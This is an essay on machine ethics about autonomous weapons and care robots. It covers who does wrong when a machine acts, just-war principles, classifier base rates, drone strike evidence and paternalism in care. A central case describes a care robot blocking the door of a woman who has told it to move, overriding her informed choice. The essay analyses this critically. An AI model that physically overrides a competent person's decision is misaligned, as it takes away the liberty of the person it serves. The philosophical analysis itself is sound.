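# Autonomous weapons and care robots: when a machine's action is wrong, and who has done the wrong

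## What does it mean to say that a machine did wrong?

Some machines act on people without anyone approving each act. A missile may pick its own target, and a robot in an old person's flat may decide when to call for help. Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine can literally do wrong when it kills the wrong people or shuts somebody in. Their dispute draws on the ethics of war, the ethics of care and machine ethics, which is the study of how machines should behave morally and how to build them so that they do. It is mostly about what makes such an act impermissible, or morally forbidden, and who has committed it: the machine, its designers or its users.

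### The destroyed city and the blocked door

In one imagined case, a commander sends an autonomous weapon to attack radar stations, ammunition stores and armoured vehicles in an enemy region. The commander sets the region and the kinds of target, activates the weapon, and approves nothing after that. The software classifies much of a city as military, and the weapon destroys the city and kills many thousands of civilians. No part has broken, and no enemy has tampered with the code. Neither the commander nor the manufacturer wanted any civilians to die.

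In the blocked door case, an old woman who shares her flat with a care robot puts on her coat to go out. The robot's software predicts that she will fall outside, so the robot rolls in front of the door and stays there. She understands the risk, wants to go anyway and tells the robot to move. No carer or relative approved blocking the door. The manufacturer wrote the rule that makes the robot do so when the predicted risk is high enough, and the prediction may well be right.

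### Four claims in one sentence

"The machine did wrong" can mean that it malfunctioned, caused something bad, acted impermissibly, or deserves blame. People switch between these meanings without noticing. The philosopher Jen Semler points out in *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) that when a computer malfunctions, its user may complain that it is doing the wrong thing and mean only that it is not performing its function. The complaint is not a moral one. Malfunction is also a poor guide to harm. A landmine that kills a child ten years after the war has worked as its makers intended, and a bomb with a dud fuse may spare a school.

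On Semler's account, good and bad apply to states of the world, while right and wrong apply to actions. Semler imagines that Dottie knocks over Shom, and then asks what Dottie is. If Dottie is a tornado, Shom's injuries are bad, but the tornado has broken no moral rule and has no function to fail at. If causing harm were enough for wrongdoing, a patch of ice would wrong the pedestrian who slips on it. Asaro makes the same point in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* with a hurricane, which kills people and destroys homes but which nobody takes for a moral agent.

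A child can do wrong without being as blameworthy as an adult. In Semler's example, Suzie punches a classmate. The punch was wrong, but few people would hold her accountable for it as they would an adult. Semler argues that adults don't call it wrong only to teach her, since people say the same about children they will never meet and about adults whose cognitive impairments put them beyond such teaching. But Semler would not call a toddler's shove wrong, any more than a tornado's damage, because a toddler who shares toys only to get playmates has no moral concepts yet.

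In Semler's example, Kanav, an adult with every capacity that Suzie lacks, steals a coworker's dog because somebody forces him to. Semler argues that the theft is still wrong, though Kanav is not responsible for it. The example is open to doubt, because if the threat was terrible enough, many people would say that taking the dog was permissible, which would leave no wrong to excuse. It works best if the threat was bad enough that one could hardly ask Kanav to resist, but not bad enough to make the theft permissible. Semler uses such cases to distinguish deontic moral agents, whose actions can be wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also deserve blame.

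The destruction of the city was indisputably a bad outcome. Whether the weapon malfunctioned depends on what one counts as its function, since the code ran as written but the commander got something quite different from what the orders described. The robot that blocked the door did what its manufacturer built it to do, and if the woman would have broken a hip on the steps, blocking her may even have led to a better outcome. Many people would still say that something wrong happened at that door. If they are right, the wrong must be that she was held there against her will, since the robot didn't malfunction and she wasn't injured. Somebody or something must then have performed the act of holding her.

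People's readiness to blame a robot is weak evidence that it deserves blame. Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026), in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, reviewed 36 studies and found that features such as human-like behaviour encourage people to see machines as moral agents. A friendly voice would presumably have the same effect whether or not the machine could do wrong.

### The machines

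An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits the description if a person sets the parameters of the target, or if its users aim it only at objects.

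It is hard to say how much a person may specify before the weapon stops counting as autonomous. According to the UN transcript of the group's September 2026 session, a weapon counts as autonomous if people give it a category of targets and it determines which objects in that category to attack. The group distinguished this from giving the weapon a specific set of targets that planners have picked out, such as a particular formation. The commander in the destroyed city named only kinds of target, so that weapon fits the description. In a working paper on the July draft (ICRC (2026)), the International Committee of the Red Cross had called the description "workable and principled" and warned against narrowing it. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a later UN transcript.

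AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed the text and that states are already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force against them on their own. Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already called such weapons a reality, at least for targets that are easy to identify, such as missiles, planes, ships and tanks. Targets are much harder to tell apart in a city, where a bus and a troop carrier may share a street.

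A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. Müller's examples of such systems' outputs range from a restaurant recommendation to a refusal of bail and an attack on a target. In care, such a system might alert a nurse that the woman has her coat on and suggest a phone call. Armies have fought with AI-assisted, partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf, and in that kind of fighting the difference between proposing and deciding can become small. An officer who has ten seconds per target and approves every one exercises little judgment. In their draft, the UN experts ask states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

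A care robot helps, monitors or accompanies people who need care, such as older or disabled people. Müller's examples are robots that lift patients or carry supplies, a robotic arm that lets a patient eat unaided, and Paro, a robot seal that gives company and comfort. Müller says these robots care only in the sense that they do jobs in places of care. In 2020, most of the field still consisted of concept studies. None of Müller's examples restrains anybody. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn expects care systems to face decisions that come closer to restraint: how insistently to remind someone to drink or take medicine, how long to wait before telling relatives that a person has not moved, and whether to monitor the person at all times. The example of the blocked door therefore goes somewhat beyond the care robots Müller describes, while the destroyed city exaggerates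 something armies already have.

### Two senses of "autonomous"

For an engineer, autonomy is a matter of degree and always relative to human control. Misselhorn gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which is autonomous to some extent because nobody steers it. A system that can adapt or learn is more autonomous. The weapon and the care robot are both autonomous in this sense, and calling them autonomous does not praise or blame them.

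Moral philosophers usually mean something far more demanding, the capacity that makes a being a person and lets it answer for what it does. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) traces to Kant the view that an agent is responsible only if circumstances do not fix in advance what it will do. This condition rules out any machine that runs a deterministic program. It may also rule out people, if physics determines what they do, and many philosophers reject it for that reason. Semler, for one, looks instead at whether an agent can respond to moral reasons.

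A machine that was autonomous in the demanding sense would have rights. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues that if a household robot were autonomous in this sense and behaved properly, it would be wrong for its owner to throw it out when a newer model appeared, or to lock it in a closet over the holidays against its will. Few people would say that an army has similar obligations to its missiles.

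According to Müller, responsibility requires autonomy, but a system can have a good deal of technical autonomy without raising any question of responsibility. Inferring that a weapon is responsible because it is an "autonomous weapon" therefore confuses two senses of "autonomous". *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to build ethical machines, avoids the phrase "autonomous moral agent" partly because "autonomous" means different things in different systems. In the blocked-door case, a robot that is autonomous in the engineer's sense overrides a woman who is autonomous in the philosopher's sense.

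### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Ethicists of technology traditionally asked how technologies such as nuclear power affect human life. Nobody takes nuclear power for a moral agent, as Misselhorn remarks elsewhere. Machine ethics adds the question of which moral standards to build into a machine that makes decisions and, in a wider sense, whether to let it make them. One can work on these questions without believing that a machine could ever be guilty of anything. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), written by machine ethicists, denies that their machines have the qualities that make humans morally responsible, and argues that the human designers and builders are to blame for a machine's unethical behaviour. Müller doubts that the field has a stable subject, because weak versions of machine ethics say that things "have an ethics" when nobody would normally describe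 them that way, and strong versions may describe machines that do not exist.

The best-known classification of ethical robots comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. The robot seal and any weapon that can hurt someone are also ethical impact agents.

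Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, mostly for safety. Moor mentions the cockpit alarm that warns a pilot who is too near the ground. A weapon that destroys itself after a set time or cannot fire outside a fixed perimeter is also an implicit ethical agent, and the UN experts' draft lists both kinds of measure. So is a lifting robot that stops when it meets resistance. Designers can also build in vice, and Misselhorn gives the example of slot machines that keep people playing as long as possible.

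Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Such a weapon would estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, compare that with the military value of the target, and hold its fire if the toll was too high. Such a care robot would weigh the woman's wish to go out against the chance of a fall. Moor thinks of these machines as acting *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. Misselhorn sees a limited similarity to Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely conforming to it. The similarity is limited because a machine has no will and no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law.

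Full ethical agents make ethical judgments too, but they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for mental states that are about something). Moor's main example is a normal adult. Such a weapon would be something like a soldier with a conscience, and such a care robot would be something like a nurse who could speak kindly and mean it. Moor thought such machines were unlikely in the foreseeable future and advised robot ethicists to aim for explicit ethical agents.

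One machine can belong to several kinds. Moor allows, in an earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. The robot at the door, with its single rule about falls, is an implicit agent at most. If its designers added a term for the woman's own wishes, and then one for how much she has missed her friends this winter, it would become more like an explicit agent without crossing any obvious boundary.

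Moor's scheme sorts machines by what they do with ethical information, not by whether they can do wrong. Semler objects that the first three kinds are not moral agents at all, because nothing in Moor's definitions gives them mental states; they are just "increasingly sophisticated systems". Moor's view of blame is close to this. He writes that people could hold a robot that falls short of full agency causally responsible and then repair it. So if an explicit ethical agent destroyed a city, "it did wrong" might still mean only that it malfunctioned or that its action had terrible results.

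### Machine, designer, operator

The first reason to look at the machine itself is that often nobody else made the decision. Misselhorn uses game-playing programs to argue that designers don't decide everything in advance. A chess program beats the people who wrote it, and AlphaGo Zero, a later version of Google DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself, so its programmers could not have foreseen every move. This is a fair reason to call such a program an agent of some sort, but it doesn't show that the program can do wrong, because nobody chooses a tornado's path either, and a tornado does no wrong.

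If the machine cannot do wrong, its designers and operators still can, but their wrongdoing will be a different act from the machine's. Semler imagines a bank manager who puts a giraffe in charge of security. When the money disappears, the giraffe has not stolen anything, because stealing is a moral concept that giraffes lack, but the manager did wrong by giving it the job. Asaro draws a similar conclusion from the example of a hurricane. Because robots are artificial, the people who design and use them bear responsibilities of their own.

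The weapon's designers may have released a targeting system after too little testing, but they did not intend to destroy a city. The care robot's manufacturer is much more directly connected to the harm, because someone there decided that the robot should close the door when the predicted risk was high, and the robot carried out that policy.

The weapon's operator is the commander, who chose the region and the kinds of target and switched the weapon on. But the commander may have had every reason to trust it, and some philosophers fear that such cases create a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but no person fairly deserves it. Under the UN experts' draft, states and individuals remain responsible because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but the draft does not specify which individuals. In the case of the blocked door, it is unclear even who the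 operator is. It could be the daughter who bought the robot, the care agency that configured it, or the woman herself, if she turned it on that morning.

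## When is killing by an autonomous weapon impermissible?

Most people who think killing is wrong make an exception for soldiers who shoot enemy soldiers in battle. Philosophers and lawyers usually state the limits of this exception as three principles. Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids them to cause civilian deaths and damage that are excessive compared with what the attack achieves, even as an unintended side effect. Necessity forbids harm that they could have avoided while achieving the same thing.

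### The principles in Additional Protocol I

States wrote versions of all three into Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times. Under Article 52, a building or vehicle is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite advantage at the time. A bridge can therefore stop being a lawful target once the front has moved. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and under Article 50 an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must presume that they are.

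Article 51's proportionality rule bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test concerns the harm the attacker could expect beforehand, not the eventual toll, and it doesn't count harm to enemy soldiers. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2016) describes proportionality more loosely, as the requirement that the weight of the harms not exceed the importance of the objective.

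Article 57 of the Protocol comes closest to the philosophers' principle of necessity, though no article quite matches it. It requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm and, if several targets would give a similar advantage, to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Many philosophers also apply necessity to enemy soldiers, and think a soldier who could capture a sleeping enemy at no risk should not shoot him.

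### Who is liable to be killed

The law sorts people into combatants and civilians. Philosophers disagree about why being a combatant should make someone liable to be killed, that is, why a combatant should lose the right not to be killed.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argues that soldiers lose their right not to be killed by becoming dangerous to other people. This applies to defenders and invaders alike, so each side may kill the other. Jeff McMahan rejects this in *Killing in War* (2009). A woman who fights back against a man trying to murder her is dangerous to him, but he gains no right to kill her. McMahan argues that people become liable to be killed when they are morally responsible for an *unjustified* threat, as the invaders are and the defenders aren't.

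Seth Lazar objected in 2010 that McMahan's view leads to a dilemma. Some conscripts on the unjust side believe what their government told them and never hit anybody, while some civilians vote for the war and build the shells. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to be killed, a great many civilians are liable. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, many of the invading soldiers are not liable. McMahan doesn't want the law to follow his theory, since nearly every army believes its own cause is just.

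The dispute affects how much an accurate weapon could achieve. On Walzer's view, a machine that never mistook a civilian for a combatant would fully satisfy the requirement of discrimination. On McMahan's view, even if an invader's machine killed only uniformed defenders, every killing would be impermissible. Better cameras wouldn't change this, because the killings are wrong because of the war itself. The people who launch the weapon have to judge whether the war is just beforehand.

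### The destroyed city

The destruction of the city violates all three principles. Besides setting the rule on proportionality, Article 51 bans any bombardment that treats several "clearly separated and distinct military objectives" in a city, town or village as one target. The drafters had the area bombing of the Second World War in mind. If the city really did contain ten radar stations, an attacker could lawfully target each of them, but could not destroy the whole area that contained them. The imagined case is worse because the software labelled homes and shops as military, so most of what the weapon hit was not a military objective.

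The attack was disproportionate because a handful of radar stations is not worth many thousands of civilian lives. It was also unnecessary, since separate strikes on the stations would have gained the same advantage.

None of this depends on the attacker being a machine. If an artillery crew had flattened the same districts because of a faulty map, the people living there would have had the same right not to be killed. If the crew had good reason to trust the map, they might deserve little blame, but the killing would still be impermissible.

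The law is less clear, because the Protocol's test of proportionality concerns expected harm. If the commander reasonably expected very few civilian deaths, the order may have satisfied that test. Some philosophers would say that the order was permissible relative to the commander's evidence, although destroying the city was impermissible relative to the facts. Nobody who knew what the weapon was about to do could permissibly have let it go ahead. Walzer allows an exception for a "supreme emergency", such as when a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had little except bombers to fight with, but a search for radar stations is not an emergency of that kind.

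### A strike that a careful soldier could make

Müller counts something as a problem for AI ethics only if people do not readily know what is right to do. By that standard, the destroyed city is too easy a case. Suppose instead that an enemy ammunition lorry is parked at a farm, guarded by two armed soldiers fighting for the aggressor. Walzer and McMahan would both call them liable. A careful soldier on the other side watches for an hour, sees the family who live there drive away, picks the smallest warhead that will suffice, and fires. That strike is permissible. Now suppose an autonomous weapon makes the same strike at the same moment, with the same result.

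None of the three principles seems to condemn the weapon's strike while allowing the soldier's, since both strikes kill the same two men and burn the same barn. But the weapon may have hit a legitimate target only by luck. Perhaps it attacks every lorry of that shape and would have fired even with the family in the yard. A soldier who shoots blindfolded and happens to hit a legitimate target has still done wrong by recklessly risking other people's lives. So whether someone may release the weapon depends on how reliably it would do what the careful soldier does, across all the farms it might reach.

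The weapon would have to do much more than recognise a lorry. Article 41 forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to fight, as long as they attempt no hostile act and don't try to escape. If one of the men at the farm drops his rifle and raises his hands, he stops being a lawful target within a second or two, and the weapon would have to detect that. It would also have to distinguish a man who has collapsed from one who has lain down to take aim, and to cope with soldiers who fake surrender in order to attack, which the Protocol also bans.

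Surrender used to depend on an enemy being there to see it. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a captured Russian who saw drones on the battlefield but no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered.

To judge proportionality, the weapon would need to estimate civilian harm. Software can predict what a given warhead will do to a given wall, but finding out who is behind the wall is much harder. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguished the easy proportionality problem of choosing the munition and aim to limit the damage from the hard problem of deciding whether the target is worth any civilian deaths at all.

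There is no agreed way to weigh destroying a lorryload of shells against a farmer's life. A programmer can write one into the software, and the weapon will apply it more consistently than any officer would. But destroying the lorry matters a good deal on the eve of an offensive and hardly at all during a ceasefire, and the weapon can't tell which situation it is in unless somebody supplies that information.

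MacIntosh distinguishes two conceptions of law. On the "rote" conception, law consists of unambiguous rules that officials apply literally. On the "deliberation" conception, people argue about what ambiguous rules mean and whether they fit the case. MacIntosh thinks machines could take over much more of the law on the first conception than on the second, though even on the second they might enforce parking rules or check tax returns. A ban on firing within 200 metres of a marked hospital is close to a parking rule, but the standard of "excessive" is not, and experienced military lawyers disagree about what meets it.

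Necessity requires comparing the attack with alternatives, such as waiting ten minutes, using a smaller warhead or attacking a different lorry further from any house. Under Article 57, an attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An attacker can do this more easily with a drone that can circle and break off than with an artillery shell, even one fired by a person.

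### Why 95% accuracy may not be enough

A classifier's headline accuracy says little about how many civilians it would mark for attack. The following numbers are invented, as an illustration. A weapon's cameras pass over 10,000 people in a town, of whom 2%, or 200, are combatants. The classifier is right 95% of the time about combatants and 95% of the time about civilians. It flags 190 of the 200 combatants. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 civilians, which is 490 people. So only 190 of the 680 people it flags are combatants, or about 28%. As a formula:

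P(combatant | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

If the weapon attacked everyone it flagged in this town, nearly three in four of those attacked would be civilians. A commander who hears "95% accurate" may instead imagine one civilian among every twenty people killed. With 99% accuracy for both groups, a third of the people flagged would still be civilians. If the classifier still caught 95% of the combatants, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian in a thousand for 95% of the people flagged to be combatants.

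The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many of the people in view are combatants as much as on the software. In a trench system where half of them are combatants, the original classifier's flags would be right 95% of the time. Using the same weapon might therefore be permissible over a trench but not over a market.

Having the classifier check each person twice helps only if its errors on the two checks are independent. If they were, 88% of the people in the town whom it flagged both times would be combatants. But a farmer's spade that looks like a rifle in one frame will probably look like a rifle in the next.

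The same arithmetic applies to human analysts. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, describes American "signature strikes", in which the attackers don't know who their targets are and choose them by behaviour they associate with militants. If the pattern matches a hundred wedding guests for every militant, a person who matches it is probably a wedding guest. Bellaby expects developers to want drones that decide on such strikes autonomously. Article 50 sets no numerical threshold for doubt, but a flag that is wrong nearly three times in four surely leaves considerable doubt.

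### Would a robot behave better than a frightened soldier?

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin accepts that robots would make mistakes, and argues only that they could obey the laws of war better than human soldiers actually do. That is a low standard, since in a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted mistreating some.

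Arkin's main reason is that a robot need not protect itself. A frightened young soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, because the car might carry a bomb. A robot could let the car come closer, risking only its own destruction. It would also feel no anger, as a soldier might after a friend's death. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to ignore evidence that contradicts what they expect to see, which may have contributed to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988. Arkin later designed the ethical governor, software meant to stop a robot from firing unlawfully.

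MacIntosh goes further, arguing that programmers can take their time and have colleagues and outside groups check their rules for bias, and that the machine then applies those rules without tiring or taking sides. Suppose a country wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use the weapons to avenge old religious conflicts. MacIntosh suggests that autonomous weapons, programmed by the country supplying them, might spare more lives and lead to a more lasting peace. This assumes that that country's programmers are more impartial than its allies, which may not be true.

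Sharkey first objects, in a passage that Bellaby quotes, that cameras, sonars, lasers and similar sensors might reveal that something is human, "but they could not tell us much else". Computer vision has improved enormously since then, which weakens this objection but affects the rest of Sharkey's case less. The Protocol defines a civilian negatively, as anyone who is not a combatant, and Sharkey argues that no programmer can turn this into a test that a machine could run. A sharper picture of a man's rifle won't establish whether he is an insurgent, a shepherd or a policeman, because that depends on where he is and what everyone around him is doing.

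MacIntosh partly agrees, and thinks the rules of law and morality are easier to automate than the perception they rely on. But MacIntosh considers this only a limit of the technology at a given time, and thinks machines become acceptable once they do a job at least as well as fallible humans.

The comparison with a frightened soldier may also make the robot look better than it is. A pilot who flies a drone from a container hundreds of kilometres away is in no danger either, and can use the same cameras and software. To justify removing the pilot, Arkin would have to show that the robot does better than the pilot and the software together. A panicking platoon may commit one massacre, but a fault in a program that runs on ten thousand weapons can repeat the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur. An average error rate can hide that risk, which might lead to something like the destroyed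 city.

Bellaby also reports Asaro's worry that autonomous weapons make it easier to start a war. If so, more civilians could die overall even if each strike killed fewer. A soldier's feelings also sometimes save people. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, declined to shoot an enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands, although the laws of war would have allowed it. A robot that fired would have violated none of the three principles, though many people would think less of it for doing so. Some critics go further and object on grounds of dignity even to a machine that makes no mistakes.

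If robots killed fewer civilians than any alternative, including pilots with good software, that would be a strong reason to use them. Arkin's case therefore depends on evidence about what such weapons do.

### Accuracy in Ukraine and elsewhere

Most available figures concern drones whose targets a pilot has already chosen. *Engines of war*, citing CSIS, describes AI guidance in Ukraine that locks onto the target from two kilometres away or more and keeps the drone flying if jamming cuts the radio link. Drones that a pilot steers all the way hit their targets 10–20% of the time, and with the guidance the rate can reach 70–80%. Breaking Defense (2025) gave a more modest estimate, that AI-assisted drones are three or four times as likely to hit. Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7% for its Lancet drone by mid-2024, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College publication.

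In these figures, a hit means that the drone struck the target the pilot picked. If the pilot mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier and the drone destroys the bus, that counts as a hit. The gain still matters morally, because a drone that misses its target may hit a house instead. But the figures are not evidence that a machine can choose targets well, and they don't include civilian deaths, so we can't use them to compare how many civilians machines and human pilots kill.

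Fully autonomous attacks are still much rarer than assisted ones. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) found in August that drones were becoming more autonomous but still needed significant involvement from pilots. The technology is moving towards less pilot involvement. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes Ukraine's Bumblebee drones, which can recognise a target, lock onto it and attack with or without a pilot.

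The best-documented autonomous attack on civilians took place in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports evidence that nobody was steering it. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage. The computer from the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so they could read which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. This account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have a stake in the matter, though the newspaper's reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones.

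An operator had apparently programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and left it to pick the final target there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the software was trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a building and blew up nearby.

The software may have recognised the propane tanks perfectly. The drone failed at steering, but the larger moral failure probably came earlier, when someone chose an ordinary petrol station in a city as the target. A propane tank is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action, and nothing in the reports suggests that the drone's software could establish that. Whoever chose the target had to settle the question before launch. Unless the station was supplying the army,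 the attack would have been impermissible even if the drone had flown flawlessly or a person had piloted it.

Evidence on decision-support systems, where a person still approves the strike, goes back further. Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in drone video and other data. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation with the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia after it arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after.

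The larger number of strikes alone would account for about two thirds of the increase in deaths. The minimum death toll per strike also rose, from about 0.39 to 0.52, but Maven may not be the cause. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet an earlier standard of near certainty. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot separate the two effects. The figures still count against any confident claim that Maven made the strikes in Somalia more precise.

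Shabibi also reports a single strike in which Maven's role is clearer. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, says he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander misjudged who was in it.

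## When may a care robot restrict a person's liberty?

A care robot that blocks a door usually does so for the good of the person it stops, whereas an army uses a weapon against its enemies. The old woman in her coat threatens nobody, so no one can argue that she is liable to be harmed. The usual defence of stopping her is paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. Most people accept a lot of paternalism towards toddlers and very little towards healthy adults. Families and carers often treat old people who need help as somewhere in between, and writers on care robots disagree about whether this is right.

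### Safety, but not by any means available

In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, Noel and Amanda Sharkey start from the widely accepted duty of carers to protect the people in their charge from physical harm. They argue that this duty does not justify every means of protection. A straitjacket and a padded room would keep almost anybody safe, but in most cases they would violate the person's rights to liberty and to protection from psychological cruelty. A carer therefore has to weigh safety against those rights and privacy, and the balance depends on the person's age, health and mental faculties.

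In one of their examples, an elderly person opens a drawer full of sharp kitchen knives. A carer would normally be wrong to spring on her and restrain her. If doctors had diagnosed her with severe suicidal tendencies, the same act might be appropriate or even obligatory. If she had dementia but was well enough to live at home, even a warning might be out of place and irritating. If a small child opened the drawer, the carer should simply put the knives out of reach. A robot's camera might record much the same scene each time, but the recording would lack most of the facts that determine how the carer should respond.

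The Sharkeys' best case for letting a robot intervene is a child or an old person about to walk into heavy traffic. They accept that someone steering the robot by remote control would be irresponsible not to use it to stop her. They are more worried about a robot that acts on its own, because whether it intervenes would depend on how its software classifies danger. They fear a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". A robot that keeps an old woman out of traffic might also take away her bottle of alcohol, in case she gets drunk and falls.

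A slippery-slope argument is weak unless there is some reason to expect each step to lead to the next, and here there may be one. A manufacturer gets complaints, and perhaps a lawsuit, when a customer breaks a hip, but nobody sues over a missed walk, so the list of dangers will tend to grow. The bottle also differs importantly from the road, because the woman with the bottle knows what is in it, while the woman who steps off the kerb has probably not seen the lorry.

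The Sharkeys also object that nobody has authorised the robot's restrictions. They argue that if a robot restrains an old person or keeps her out of certain places, this could amount to imprisonment in her home without trial. Carers may already restrict people's liberty in some circumstances, but the law has procedures for such decisions, and the Sharkeys fear that technology could covertly erode the right to liberty without due process. They also doubted that robots could predict what people intend. Software has since become better at interpreting a scene, which weakens that doubt but doesn't answer the procedural objection. In the blocked-door case, someone at the manufacturer chose a threshold of risk, and nobody has considered whether it should apply to this woman.

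### Informed and uninformed choices

John Stuart Mill discussed a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a passer-by may seize him and pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, and the man is not a child, delirious or too distracted to think, Mill says others should warn him and then let him decide. Philosophers now often call the first kind of interference soft paternalism, and overriding an informed choice hard paternalism.

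Suppose builders removed the woman's front steps this morning and she doesn't know. The robot may stand in the doorway for the few seconds it takes to tell her. Once she understands and says she will use the back door, the robot no longer has a reason to block her. In the original case it never had this reason, because she already knew she might fall.

A predicted fall is only a risk, like the danger in Mill's second bridge example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she goes out 300 times a year and falls three times. The robot blocks the 60 riskiest outings and prevents two of the three falls. She loses 58 harmless outings, or 29 for every fall prevented. Whether that is worth it depends on how much the outings matter to her, which she knows far better than the robot's manufacturer does. Even if she were certain to fall, she might still choose to go out, for example to her sister's funeral.

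### Six ways to intervene

A robot could inform the woman, warn her, alert another person, withhold its help, block her way or hold her. Her consent, a lack of decision-making capacity, or the risk to her or to other people can justify each of these actions. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular choice.

Telling someone that the pavement is icy needs very little justification, but even information can be unwelcome. In *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) describe an imaginary patient called Marie, who has ulcers. She likes the robot's reminders to take her antibiotics but dislikes its reminders to raise her leg. If she has capacity, she should be able to turn off the leg reminders and keep the antibiotic ones.

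A warning is meant to change her mind, so its tone has to match the evidence. If the chance of a fall is one in thirty and the robot says "You will fall", it is controlling her through fear, which would be wrong even if the door stayed open. For someone who can't follow an explanation of the risk, a calm suggestion to wait for her daughter may work better.

Alerting someone else doesn't stop the person in the robot's care, but it takes away some of their privacy and may bring somebody who will stop them. A phone call that ends with a family moving someone into a care home restricts that person far more than a robot that stands in the doorway for a minute, so the six steps are only roughly in order of severity. In Jenkins and Draper's example, Louis is 75, falls regularly, usually gets up by himself, and doesn't let the robot tell his relatives. After one fall he couldn't get up for some time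 and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him. He could agree in advance that the robot should call them if he has been on the floor for ten minutes. Even without an agreement, the robot should call for help if he is badly hurt and can't answer. If he lacked the capacity to decide for himself, a serious risk would usually justify the call, since calling would let someone who knows him decide what to do. EthEl, a medication-reminder robot, uses only these milder steps.

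Withholding help can be trivial or very serious. In *Granny and the robots*, another paper by the Sharkeys, an old person asks a robot to throw them off the balcony, and few people would want it to obey. A robot should also refuse to bring a drunk person their car keys, even if they have capacity, because they might kill somebody else. But if a woman can't get out of her chair without the robot, its refusal to lift her confines her as effectively as a locked door and should need the same justification. In the Louis scenario, the daughters-in-law take away his walking sticks so that he will use a frame. Most people who discussed this with the researchers thought the relatives should have consulted a health professional first.

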